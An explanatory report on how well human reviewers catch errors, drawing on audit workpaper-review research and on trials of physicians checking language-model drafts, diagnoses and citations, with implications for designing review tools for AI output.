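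Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested whether each rank should look only for the errors it finds best. They found that reviewers who concentrated on one kind of error were less accurate than those who looked for everything. Bamber, Ramsay and colleagues (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, describe a study of 35 managers and 39 seniors in which specialised reviews took longer on average and had a higher error rate. One possible reason is that the two kinds of error are hard to separate in practice. For example, a total that looks wrong may be the first sign that the preparer ran the wrong test.

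### How much does review find?

*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) reports that reviewers rarely find more than half of the errors researchers plant, even in highly simplified experiments, and find less than half in somewhat more realistic settings. The best result it cites is 75%, for industry specialists looking for errors common in their own industry.

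These rates are the best benchmark in the audit research for how much human review finds, because the researchers knew how many errors there were. On a real audit, nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. But reviewers in an experiment may look more carefully because they suspect a test, or less carefully because no client will suffer, so rates in practice could be higher or lower.

Reviewers also tend to be too sure of their judgments about errors. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that staff and senior auditors were overconfident, with no difference between the two ranks. Their confidence is therefore a poor guide to which workpapers need a second review.

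### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and each of two reviewers would find 60 of them working alone. The first reviewer leaves 40. If the reviewers' misses are independent, meaning the second is as likely to find one of those 40 as any other error, the second will find 24 of them and 16 will remain. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, all 40 remain.

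Reviewers can miss the same errors even when they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 50 of the errors are invented citations, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 50 are omissions, which each finds 30% of the time. Each reviewer still finds 60 errors. Together they miss 1% of the citations (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the omissions (0.7 × 0.7), so about 25 errors remain, nearly all of them omissions.

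Two reviewers catch more when they have opposite strengths. If one finds 90% of the citation errors and 30% of the omissions, and the other does the reverse, together they miss 7% of each kind (0.1 × 0.7).

| How the two reviewers' misses are related | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The second misses everything the first missed | 40 |
| Both find the same errors easy and the same errors hard | 25 |
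| Their misses are independent | 16 |
| Each is good at finding what the other tends to miss | 7 |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a mixed pair can catch more errors than two people of the same rank. A firm also shouldn't be reassured when two reviewers report the same errors, since they may have missed the same ones.

In practice, the second reviewer also knows that someone has already checked the work, which might lead them to miss errors. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) compared the errors real teams found with the combined total they calculated for seniors and managers who had worked separately. In their own industry, real teams found fewer mechanical errors than calculated, but as many conceptual ones. Outside their specialty, they found fewer of both than calculated.

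One likely reason is that people check less carefully when they share responsibility. If each of the two reviewers in the example relaxes and finds only 40% of the errors, 36 remain even if their misses are independent. That is hardly better than the 40 that one careful reviewer would leave.

### Why the second reviewer needs an independent view

A second person can notice evidence that the first one neglected. Ballou describes a 1993 experiment by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers evaluated the information behind a preparer's conclusion. The reviewers later recalled more of the evidence against the conclusion than of the evidence for it, and they recalled the contradictory evidence better than preparers did.

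This makes sense because someone who has reached a conclusion has already found a way to discount the evidence against it. A reviewer hasn't, so they are more likely to notice a fact that doesn't fit. But the reviewers in this experiment had seen the evidence, and someone who reads only the finished memo can't recall a contradictory fact that the preparer left out.

Ballou also argues that reviewers "inherit" the preparer's conclusion, because they read it before forming their own. They then ask whether the file supports that conclusion, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would reach it from the evidence themselves. The auditors who kept last year's ratings had a similar problem, but here a colleague has recently endorsed the answer. By the time a partner sees an AI memo, the model may have drafted the conclusion and two people may have approved it without anyone reaching it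 independently.

As with a first review, it would help to read the source documents before the memo. A second reviewer should also form a provisional conclusion before opening the first reviewer's comments. Relying on memory of an earlier reading would be risky. Ballou cites Moeckel and Plumlee's finding that auditors were often as confident when they misremembered evidence as when they remembered it correctly.

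Even an independent reviewer can be limited by what the preparer collected. Junior auditors may gather less or poorer evidence when they must question a much more experienced client. Hatfield, an accounting professor, warns that review may not make up for this.

### Review notes and a memory aid

Ballou's experiment on review notes and guidance shows how hard it is for reviewers to keep an independent view. The evidence didn't fully support the client's explanation for an unusual fluctuation and didn't rule out a misstatement, so the 78 reviewers (22 managers and 56 seniors) shouldn't have approved the workpaper. But the case gave reviewers little reason for suspicion, because it described the client as honest and financially healthy and the preparer as highly competent.

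Ballou's guidance was a short memory aid. It reminded reviewers that an explanation can be true without accounting for the whole fluctuation, that errors or fraud might be the cause, and that they should consider what they knew about the client and its industry. Ballou left out a list of specific explanations to avoid narrowing reviewers' thinking as a checklist would.

Reviewers rated the paper on four 100-point scales, including how likely they were to sign off on it. The table shows their average totals. Lower totals mean a more critical review.

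| | No review notes | Review notes |
|---|---|---|
| No memory aid | 229 | 239 |
| Memory aid | 199 | 232 |

Among reviewers without the aid, the 10-point difference between those with notes and those without could easily be due to chance. The notes therefore did harm mainly by cancelling the benefit of the aid. Only 7 of the 38 sets of notes included a reason to doubt the preparer's conclusion or an alternative explanation. Most dealt with documentation or contained requests for more work to support the explanation already in the file.

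The evidence is modest because each group had only about 20 people, scores varied widely within groups, and Ballou measured how acceptable reviewers found the paper, not whether they let an actual misstatement through. Still, it suggests that a firm should ask reviewers of AI drafts to consider other possible conclusions before they start writing corrections.

### How the form of review changes the preparer's work

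Review can also improve a file before the reviewer opens it. Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) asked audit seniors to assess whether a client could stay in business. Some expected to discuss their work with a reviewer face to face, and others expected an electronic review, in which the reviewer reads the file and sends comments. Carrasco reports that those who expected a meeting made better judgments but took longer. They also felt more accountable to their manager, according to Hegazy and Kamareldawla.

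A preparer who expects a meeting has to be ready for questions that aren't in the file, while one who expects an electronic review can wait for the comments and then look up the answers. The effect also appears outside judgments about a client's survival. Hegazy and Kamareldawla describe a 2010 experiment by Payne and colleagues on customers' unpaid bills, in which auditors who expected an interactive review examined the evidence more thoroughly and were better at identifying a warning sign of fraud.

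Telling auditors that their work will be reviewed may not improve it. In Hegazy and Kamareldawla's experiment, senior auditors in Egypt who expected a review did not assess risks or choose audit reports significantly better than those who expected none. The researchers suggest that weak regulation there puts too little pressure on auditors.

*A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) reports strong evidence that auditors tailor workpapers to their reviewer's preferences, but finds that reviewers are less aware that their own subordinates do this. A preparer who knows that a manager always checks the arithmetic may take more care with it than with the rest of the file. The manager then finds little wrong and concludes that the file is sound.

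### What changes when the preparer is a language model?

A language model won't worry about a partner's review the way a junior auditor might. Telling it that an expert will question every statement may change what it writes, but the audit experiments can't show whether the draft becomes more accurate. Firms should therefore not assume that the prospect of review will improve a model's work as it improves a junior's.

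A meeting about the draft is also less useful when a model wrote it. A junior can say which documents they read and what bothered them about the client's answers. If a reviewer asks a model the same questions, it generates new text, which may not match how it produced the draft. If the system logged the documents it opened and the searches it ran, the log is a better source.

Knowing the preparer can help a reviewer. In *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, Asare and McDaniel (1996) found that on complex tasks, reviewers familiar with the preparer detected more incorrect conclusions. Unfamiliar reviewers redid more of the work but didn't find more errors in individual items. A reviewer could learn a model's habits quickly by reading hundreds of its drafts, but that knowledge may become outdated when the firm changes models, possibly without telling the reviewer.

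Firms may also lose a reason to review carefully, which is to teach the preparer. *Coaching Today's Auditors* reports an experiment in which 132 audit seniors reviewed a colleague's search for unrecorded debts. The workpaper contained three planted errors, including a payment the preparer should have tested but didn't. Seniors who put more effort into developing the preparer's skills also found more errors, although they took longer. Seniors expected to benefit more from coaching when the preparer was likely to return the following year, and those who expected to benefit were more inclined to coach.

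The researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of coaching, so more diligent seniors may have done more of both. But if explaining an error makes a reviewer think harder about the work, people who silently correct a model's draft will miss that benefit. A firm could ask reviewers to explain important errors to whoever maintains its prompts and checking procedures.

People who prepare a file can also find their own mistakes later, for example while tidying it for storage. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors whether they would report an error they noticed after the review ended. Auditors were generally more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, and more willing to report errors in an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from than in one that assigned blame. These effects appeared for mechanical errors but not conceptual ones. A model doesn't return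 to an old draft unless asked, so the firm loses this late check unless it schedules one.

Perhaps the largest loss when a model replaces a junior in preparing a lease summary is that one fewer person reads the lease. When a junior prepares the summary, at least one person has read the lease before the first review begins. When a model prepares it, the senior may be the first person to read the lease, or may check only the summary. The loss is easy to overlook because the firm still has the same number of reviewers. To replace the missing reader, the firm has to give someone time to read the whole lease.

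## Which designs made people check better?

Paying someone to read every source document is expensive, so a firm may hope to improve its reviews by changing the software instead. Accounting researchers have tested several features that a review tool could include, such as explanations, warnings and prompts. Some studies measured whether people's judgments improved, but others measured only whether people accepted more of the aid's advice, which is a poor way to judge a tool that can be wrong.

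### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Suppose a firm tries two tools for reviewing AI drafts. One shows a fluent explanation beside each statement, and the other shows the source passage that is supposed to support the statement. Reviewers see the same 1,000 statements with each tool, 900 true and 100 false.

| | Fluent explanations | Source passages |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted, out of 900 | 855 | 810 |
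| False statements accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 94.5% | 84% |

Reviewers using the tool with explanations let through three times as many false statements as reviewers with the source passages, even though the tool with explanations scores better on acceptance. Reviewers with the source passages also reject 45 more true statements. This is a real drawback, though often it only means taking the time to look something up again.

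The figures are invented, but the same thing can happen with any tool that is usually right, because

acceptance rate = (share true × acceptance of true statements) + (share false × acceptance of false statements)

Cutting acceptance of false statements by 60 percentage points lowers the overall acceptance rate by only 6 points when 90% of statements are true, and by 0.6 points when 99% are true. The overall acceptance rate therefore becomes a worse measure of whether people catch errors as models become more accurate.

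Alon and Dwyer (2010), in *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, report that groups with an aid listing fraud risk factors made better decisions even though they relied on the aid less. A researcher who measured only reliance would have mistaken this result for a failure.

### Engaging the user

In *Reliance on Decision Aids*, Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) compared four ways of assessing the risk that a client's managers have committed fraud. Some auditors had no aid, some used a checklist, and some received a suggested assessment from a logit model, a statistical formula that turns facts about a client into a probability. The rest used an expert system that the researchers had designed to engage auditors more, hoping that they would also rely on it more.

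Auditors who used the expert system were best at distinguishing levels of fraud risk, followed by those who used the logit model. Both groups did better than auditors who had a checklist or no aid. The expert system's users also chose more consistent audit actions afterwards than the logit model's users did.

Reviewers need to distinguish between cases more than they need to rely on a tool or be cautious in general. An auditor who rates every client's fraud risk at 8 out of 10 will never underrate a dishonest client, but the ratings won't help the audit team decide where to look. Rating dishonest clients 7 and honest ones 3 would show the team which clients to investigate. Someone reviewing an AI draft likewise has to treat false statements differently from true ones, and a tool that makes reviewers doubt everything equally won't help them do that.

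Engagement may have helped because answering the expert system's questions made auditors consider the client's facts, whereas the logit model gave them an assessment. But the two aids also used different methods, and one may have given better advice. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same recommendation and varying only what the auditors had to do to get it.

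Language models could reduce engagement because they leave people less to do. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments on this. They predict that automating work with generative AI will lower auditors' autonomous motivation, roughly the wish to do the work for its own sake, and worsen their judgment. One experiment would measure motivation, and the other would test whether auditors' judgment is worse in a later audit task done without the tool.

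### Letting the user supply an input

Some tools ask the user to choose an important input. Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, tested whether this makes auditors rely more on the result. Senior auditors from two Big Four firms judged whether a client had set aside enough money for product warranty claims. They had an independent estimate that was materially higher than management's. Some auditors chose an important input to this estimate, while others read that their team had already done so. Holmstrom also showed some auditors a spreadsheet calculation and others only the inputs and output of a predictive model.

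Auditors who chose the input felt more strongly that the estimate was their own. Holmstrom inferred their reliance on the estimate from how likely they thought it was that management's figure was misstated. Across the whole group, neither choosing the input nor seeing the calculation clearly affected reliance. The expected pattern appeared only among auditors with more experience of this kind of task, who relied least on the estimate when it came from the predictive model and somebody else had chosen the input. For them, choosing the input made up for not seeing the calculation. Other researchers should repeat this result before a firm designs a tool around it, because it holds for only one subgroup.

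Even if the effect is real, giving input did not give the auditors a better reason to rely on the tool. Holmstrom kept the estimate at the same dollar amount in every condition, so their input could not have made it more accurate. The extra reliance was still useful here, because auditors often give too much weight to management's figure and the independent estimate was evidence against it. If the estimate had been faulty, the same feeling of ownership would have done harm. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024), which Holmstrom co-wrote, examines how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. There too, whether a change in reliance is an improvement depends on how sound the AI's answer is.

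An auditor's input can justify more reliance on a tool when it adds information the tool lacks. Suppose a client extended its warranty from one year to three last spring, but the tool's data cover only one-year warranties. An auditor who enters the new term improves the estimate and has a good reason to trust it more. An auditor who picks one of three equally plausible growth rates doesn't improve the estimate, but may feel just as attached to it. Researchers could test for this by having some auditors supply a useful input and others a useless one. If reliance rose equally in both groups, the increase would be due to participation alone. Inputs that change the answer also let auditors work backward from the result they want, as they did with the sampling formula.

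People can be more alert to a tool's warnings when they helped to develop it, as auditors were with a data test for fraud. In AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, Brazel advises firms to set aside time to document how they developed such tests and to share this with everyone who will use them. By analogy, people who have spent 20 minutes refining a prompt may take the warnings in an AI draft seriously but be too easily satisfied with its reassurances. A colleague who didn't work on the prompt might review the reassuring passages better.

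### Explanations

A good explanation should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The experiments with auditors and insolvency professionals provide more evidence about acceptance than about rejection.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. The system offered three kinds of explanation. As an invented example, suppose it concludes that a client should reduce the recorded value of its stock. A trace gives the steps, such as finding that the goods now take 200 days to sell and applying the rule for slow-moving stock. A justification gives the reason behind the steps, for instance that shops usually have to discount goods that sit unsold for so long. A strategy explanation describes the general approach, such as checking the speed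 of sales before prices.

Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But a persuasive explanation is most dangerous in those fields, because a person who believes a wrong answer may never discover the mistake.

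Justifications may also be the least useful kind of explanation for catching fabricated content. The statement that shops often discount slow-moving goods is true even if a language model invented the 200 days. A reviewer who finds the reasoning sensible may not think to check the figure. A trace at least shows the reviewer the figure, which they can look up if the tool links to the sales records.

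Arnold and colleagues (2006) studied which explanations people choose by giving a working expert system and a complex case to 64 insolvency partners and managers (the experts) and 82 less senior professionals (the novices). Some explanations were available while users entered information, and described how the facts in the case were related. Others were available after the recommendation. The novices used the early explanations more than the experts did, and looked up more definitions and other basic knowledge. The experts used more of the explanations that followed the recommendation, and more of those about how to carry out a procedure.

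Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Experts who read explanations after the recommendation followed it more closely, and the more they read, the closer they came to it. Reading may not have changed their minds, because they chose what to open, and those who already agreed with the system may have been more curious about its reasons. Following the recommendation more closely also doesn't show that they judged the case better.

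Junior reviewers probably need background before they see a draft, while senior reviewers will want to question its conclusion afterwards. People tend to skip explanations that take much effort to reach, so a tool should show the important ones automatically, next to the statements they explain.

To test whether explanations improve checking, researchers need to include wrong answers with explanations as polished as those for the right ones. They can then compare how often people accept right and wrong answers, with and without explanations. If explanations raise acceptance of both by 15 points, they have made people more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

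### Searching for evidence on both sides

Wheeler and Arunachalam (2008), in *The effects of decision aid design on the information search strategies*, studied how 142 tax professionals searched for court rulings on transactions like their client's after making a recommendation to the client. The professionals tended to select cases that supported their recommendation, even when the client had since taken a different position. They were therefore defending their own earlier view, and a wish to please the client can't fully explain the bias.

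An aid that required professionals to justify themselves led them to select fewer supporting cases and consider those cases less important. With a checklist for evaluating relevant factors, they selected about as many supporting cases as without it but considered them more important. One possible reason is that a checklist gives people more ways to see a favourable case as relevant, while having to justify a position reminds them that someone may raise the unfavourable ones.

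A one-sided search can produce misleading advice even if every statement in it is true. Suppose 12 court cases bear on a transaction, and the taxpayer won six and lost six. An adviser who cites five wins and one loss may describe each case accurately but still makes an even chance look like a safe position. A reviewer who checked the six citations would find no errors, and could discover the omission only by searching for the other cases.

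Wheeler and Arunachalam measured how people searched, not whether their final advice was right. Search is still more relevant to review than whether people accept a recommendation, because they can't weigh contrary evidence they haven't found. The result also shows that asking for reasons doesn't always entrench a view, although it did when Koonce's auditors wrote down why an explanation might be correct. A review tool should probably ask explicitly for the best evidence on the other side. Timing matters too, since Roberts found that students who saw an aid's recommendation before searching looked mainly for evidence to support it.

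### Warnings

The wording of a claim about a decision aid's accuracy can affect how much people rely on the aid. Septiari and Goedono (2020), in *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*, tested whether a warning removes this effect. In Indonesia, 78 participants (65 undergraduates and 13 people on a professional accounting programme) estimated how much a client's customers would fail to pay. They then saw an aid's estimate and could revise their own.

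Some participants read that the aid was correct in 8 cases out of 10, and others read the equivalent statement that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. Before revising their estimates, some also read a weak warning that the way information is described can bias decisions. Others read a strong warning that the wording they had just seen was positive or negative and might affect them.

| Average reliance (0 = none, 1 = full) | "Correct 8 times in 10" | "Incorrect 2 times in 10" |
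|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Weak warning | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Strong warning | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without a warning, participants who read the favourable wording relied on the aid more than three times as much as those who did not. With either warning, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Septiari and Goedono conclude that warnings can help auditors make the best decisions.

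That conclusion goes too far. The warnings made reliance more consistent mainly by lowering it among people who had read the favourable wording, to about the same low level as the others'. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only reliance. The best weight for an aid that is right 80% of the time may well be more than 0.2. If so, the warnings worsened the estimates of people who had read the favourable wording. The experiment was also small, with 12 to 14 people in each group after the researchers excluded 26 of the original 104 for failing checks on whether they had taken in the conditions.

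The effect of wording still matters when a firm buys a review tool. A seller might advertise that 97% of the tool's citations are accurate, while a cautious manager might tell staff that 3 in 100 are wrong. The firm could easily give reviewers both versions, but they would still need warnings on particular statements to know which citations to doubt.

### Prompts that direct attention

Prompts that tell people what to think about have a better record than warnings. Experienced auditors rated a weak test more critically when they listed its weaknesses before seeing its result. An instruction to focus on the direction of each change helped auditors correct old ratings in prefilled forms.

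The most detailed evidence on prompts comes from Simon's dissertation on linking warning signs to managers' goals, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*. Simon gave auditors a case that Asare and Wright had built around a real fraud. The 85 auditors in the analysis averaged about 32 months' experience, and most worked for Big Four firms. All received the same warning signs and eight financial ratios.

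About half then had to note which ratios surprised them, list up to three goals that might lead management to commit fraud, and match the warning signs and ratios to each goal. In Simon's example, a client has sharply raised some customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. An auditor might put this down to carelessness, but if managers want to extend a run of rising profits, the same facts suggest they may be selling to riskier customers and hiding the likely losses.

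| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fraud risks identified | 1.61 | 2.26 |
| All fraud risks identified | 3.91 | 4.05 |
| Average share of risks that were relevant | 40% | 52% |
| Minutes taken | 36 | 46 |

Auditors with the prompt identified more of the relevant risks without writing a much longer list. This is better evidence of improved checking than a higher rating of fraud risk would be. Auditors who identified more irrelevant risks also planned more irrelevant tests, so the quality of the list carried over into the plan.

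Some of the gain may have come from spending ten extra minutes on the case. Since every auditor worked on a fraud case, the experiment can't show whether the prompt leads people to suspect honest managers. When Simon excluded five auditors with less than a year's experience, the difference in the share of relevant risks was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in their number still was.

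Simon tested another prompt that didn't help. Some auditors had to record whether they expected each ratio to rise, fall or stay about the same before seeing the client's year-end figures. They identified no more relevant risks than the other auditors, and both groups took about 41 minutes. Simon suggests that auditors may form such expectations without being told to, because auditing standards already require it. A prompt probably helps only if it makes people do something they would otherwise skip, so a box asking reviewers to confirm that they have read the draft carefully is unlikely to help much.

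The prompt about goals also avoids a problem with restrictive lists, because reviewers have to come up with the answers themselves. Someone reviewing an AI summary of a borrower's finances could likewise start from the lender's goal of being repaid, list what could prevent repayment, such as the borrower losing a licence or a major supplier, and check whether the summary covers each one. The reviewer could also ask what the borrower would prefer the lender not to notice.

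### Features for a review tool

None of these experiments tested a tool for reviewing AI drafts, so the counterparts in the table are inferences.

| Feature | Evidence | Likely counterpart in a tool for reviewing AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| An expert system designed to engage the user | Auditors distinguished better between levels of fraud risk | Questions about the source documents that the reviewer answers before the draft opens |
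| An input supplied by the user | Experienced auditors relied more on an opaque estimate, although its accuracy was unchanged | A place to enter facts the model lacked, with a log of every change and the answer that followed |
| A justification for the advice | Auditors found the advice more acceptable; this doesn't show that they caught more errors | The supporting source passage beside each statement, with any general argument kept separate |
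| Explanations before and after the recommendation | Novices used the early ones more and experts the later ones; experts who read the later ones followed the advice more | Background and definitions before the draft for juniors, and reasons beside the conclusion for seniors |
| A requirement to justify | Tax professionals searched less one-sidedly | A required entry for the best evidence against the draft's conclusion |
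| A checklist of factors to evaluate | Tax professionals gave supporting cases more importance | Space for evidence on both sides of each factor |
| A warning about wording | Reliance depended less on how the aid's accuracy was described; no measure of accuracy | Error rates stated both ways, and warnings attached to particular statements |
| A prompt to link warning signs to managers' goals | Auditors identified more relevant fraud risks | A prompt to list what could harm the reader of the document, then look for each item in the draft and the sources |

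## What happens when professionals check language-model drafts?

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in AI drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Researchers have done this with physicians, who now receive draft letters and suggested diagnoses from language models. These trials test professional review of AI text more directly than the audit experiments do, but they cover wrong content much better than missing content.

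### Physicians editing replies to patients

Many patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, either objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

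In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians checked AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Some physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal properly with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. If those percentages apply to each draft, seven to nine physicians sent it unedited, and another four to eight changed something but left the error in. Like the notes by Ballou's audit reviewers, these edits don't show a supervisor that the review was careful.

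Only five to seven of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) caught the error in each faulty draft, whether it was an inaccuracy or an omission. This doesn't support the idea that omissions are much harder to find, but four drafts are too few to settle the question. An inaccuracy can also be as hard to notice as an omission if the reply reads well and the contradicting fact is in the patient's medical record.

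The simulation had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so we can't tell how many harmful replies they would have sent without AI. A physician writing without a draft might also forget to tell a patient to seek urgent care, but would be less likely to make the same factual mistakes as the model.

Physicians may also treat drafts differently at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots at real clinics, physicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than replies written by clinicians, so some of this editing was probably cutting. Frequent edits therefore don't show that physicians in clinics find more errors than those in Biro's study did.

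### When the suggested diagnosis is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

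Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If all the loss occurred in the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points per faulty case.

The researchers attribute the gap in performance to automation bias, but their comparison can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of getting less help. A physician who recognises a faulty recommendation, rejects it and works out the diagnosis alone may still do worse than a colleague who was given the right answer. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap was due to harm from the faulty recommendations.

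Another experiment did have an unaided baseline. In the simulated diagnostic study reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than at baseline. The AI may not have been a language model, but the result makes it more likely that faulty advice does harm.

The trial in Pakistan also shows that faulty advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Every physician had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

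### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

An obvious remedy is to show people the sources behind an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. CORA searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a question.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its citations. After judging whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

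The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. We can use the published counts to work out what happened when the system was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. Physicians had been right on their own in 48 of these, but they ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the 92. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none of them found the right one afterwards.

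Physicians also rejected good advice. They gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, slightly more than the 61 they got wrong when CORA was wrong. If they had adopted all of CORA's answers, they would have been right 644 times instead of 608.

Trials of GPT-4 and later systems have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In the same group's later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't automatically outperform the model. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that physicians improved whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion, but physicians working with the AI didn't reliably outperform the AI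 alone.

A reviewer who could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones would improve on the model's work. Physicians often don't improve on it, which suggests that they spoil or reject about as many right answers as they correct wrong ones. Review can still be useful, because some errors matter more than others and a physician may catch the dangerous ones. But a firm shouldn't assume that adding a human reviewer makes the output more accurate overall.

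The citations in Chanda's experiment seem to have done both good and harm. The table covers the decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

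A real source can easily seem to support a wrong answer. For example, the system may recommend a drug for a patient with one form of rosacea and cite a guideline that recommends the drug for a different form. A physician who checks only that the guideline exists and names the drug will find nothing wrong.

These results don't prove that citations caused physicians to give up right answers. The researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support in its sources. There were also only 48 decisions in which CORA contradicted a right answer.

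The citations carried useful information, so ignoring them would be a mistake. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Among decisions with seemingly supportive citations, physicians corrected 93 wrong answers and abandoned 15 right ones. Someone reviewing a memo therefore has to find the quoted passage and also check whether it applies to the client.

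Chanda's experiment required physicians to rate each source, so they had to look at it. Reviewers at work can skip the sources, and they are more likely to when checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

### Why some physicians resist

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports experiments with physicians on published endocrinology cases. The physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one when the AI erred, but they sometimes failed to adopt its correct suggestions. They were most easily misled when the AI's output appeared early and with little help in interpreting it.

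Roberts found a similar effect of timing among students. But forming an answer first protects only partly. All of Chanda's physicians did so, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

Experience also helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

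| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but even they got most of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were ratings from a simulated system, so the experiment can't show how people respond to confident prose. Many researchers suspect that fluent writing makes people more trusting, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

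Experienced people may also gain less from a model when it is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less-experienced physicians performed better with language models' lists of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not. Biased output greatly reduced the gain. A firm that measures only how much AI improves people's work might therefore give it first to its juniors, who are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

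### What models leave out

Of the trials above, only Biro's included omissions. Wrong answers are easier to define, which is one reason to plant them instead. To count omissions, researchers must first decide what the text should contain, and the result depends heavily on that decision. If a lease summary leaves out 2 of 20 listed facts, its omission rate is 10%. If a lawyer considers only 5 of the 20 essential, and both missing facts are among them, the same summary's rate is 40%.

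Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and developed a tool to judge AI drafts against real doctors' replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). They tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often introduced errors and unnecessary details, and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, according to C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. Editing a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

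A physician can easily overlook that a draft reply lacks a necessary question, because the reply may still answer everything the patient asked. For example, a patient might ask which painkiller to take for a headache, and the draft might recommend one at the correct dose without including a question about changes in vision. A physician who checks the drug and the dose will find no error.

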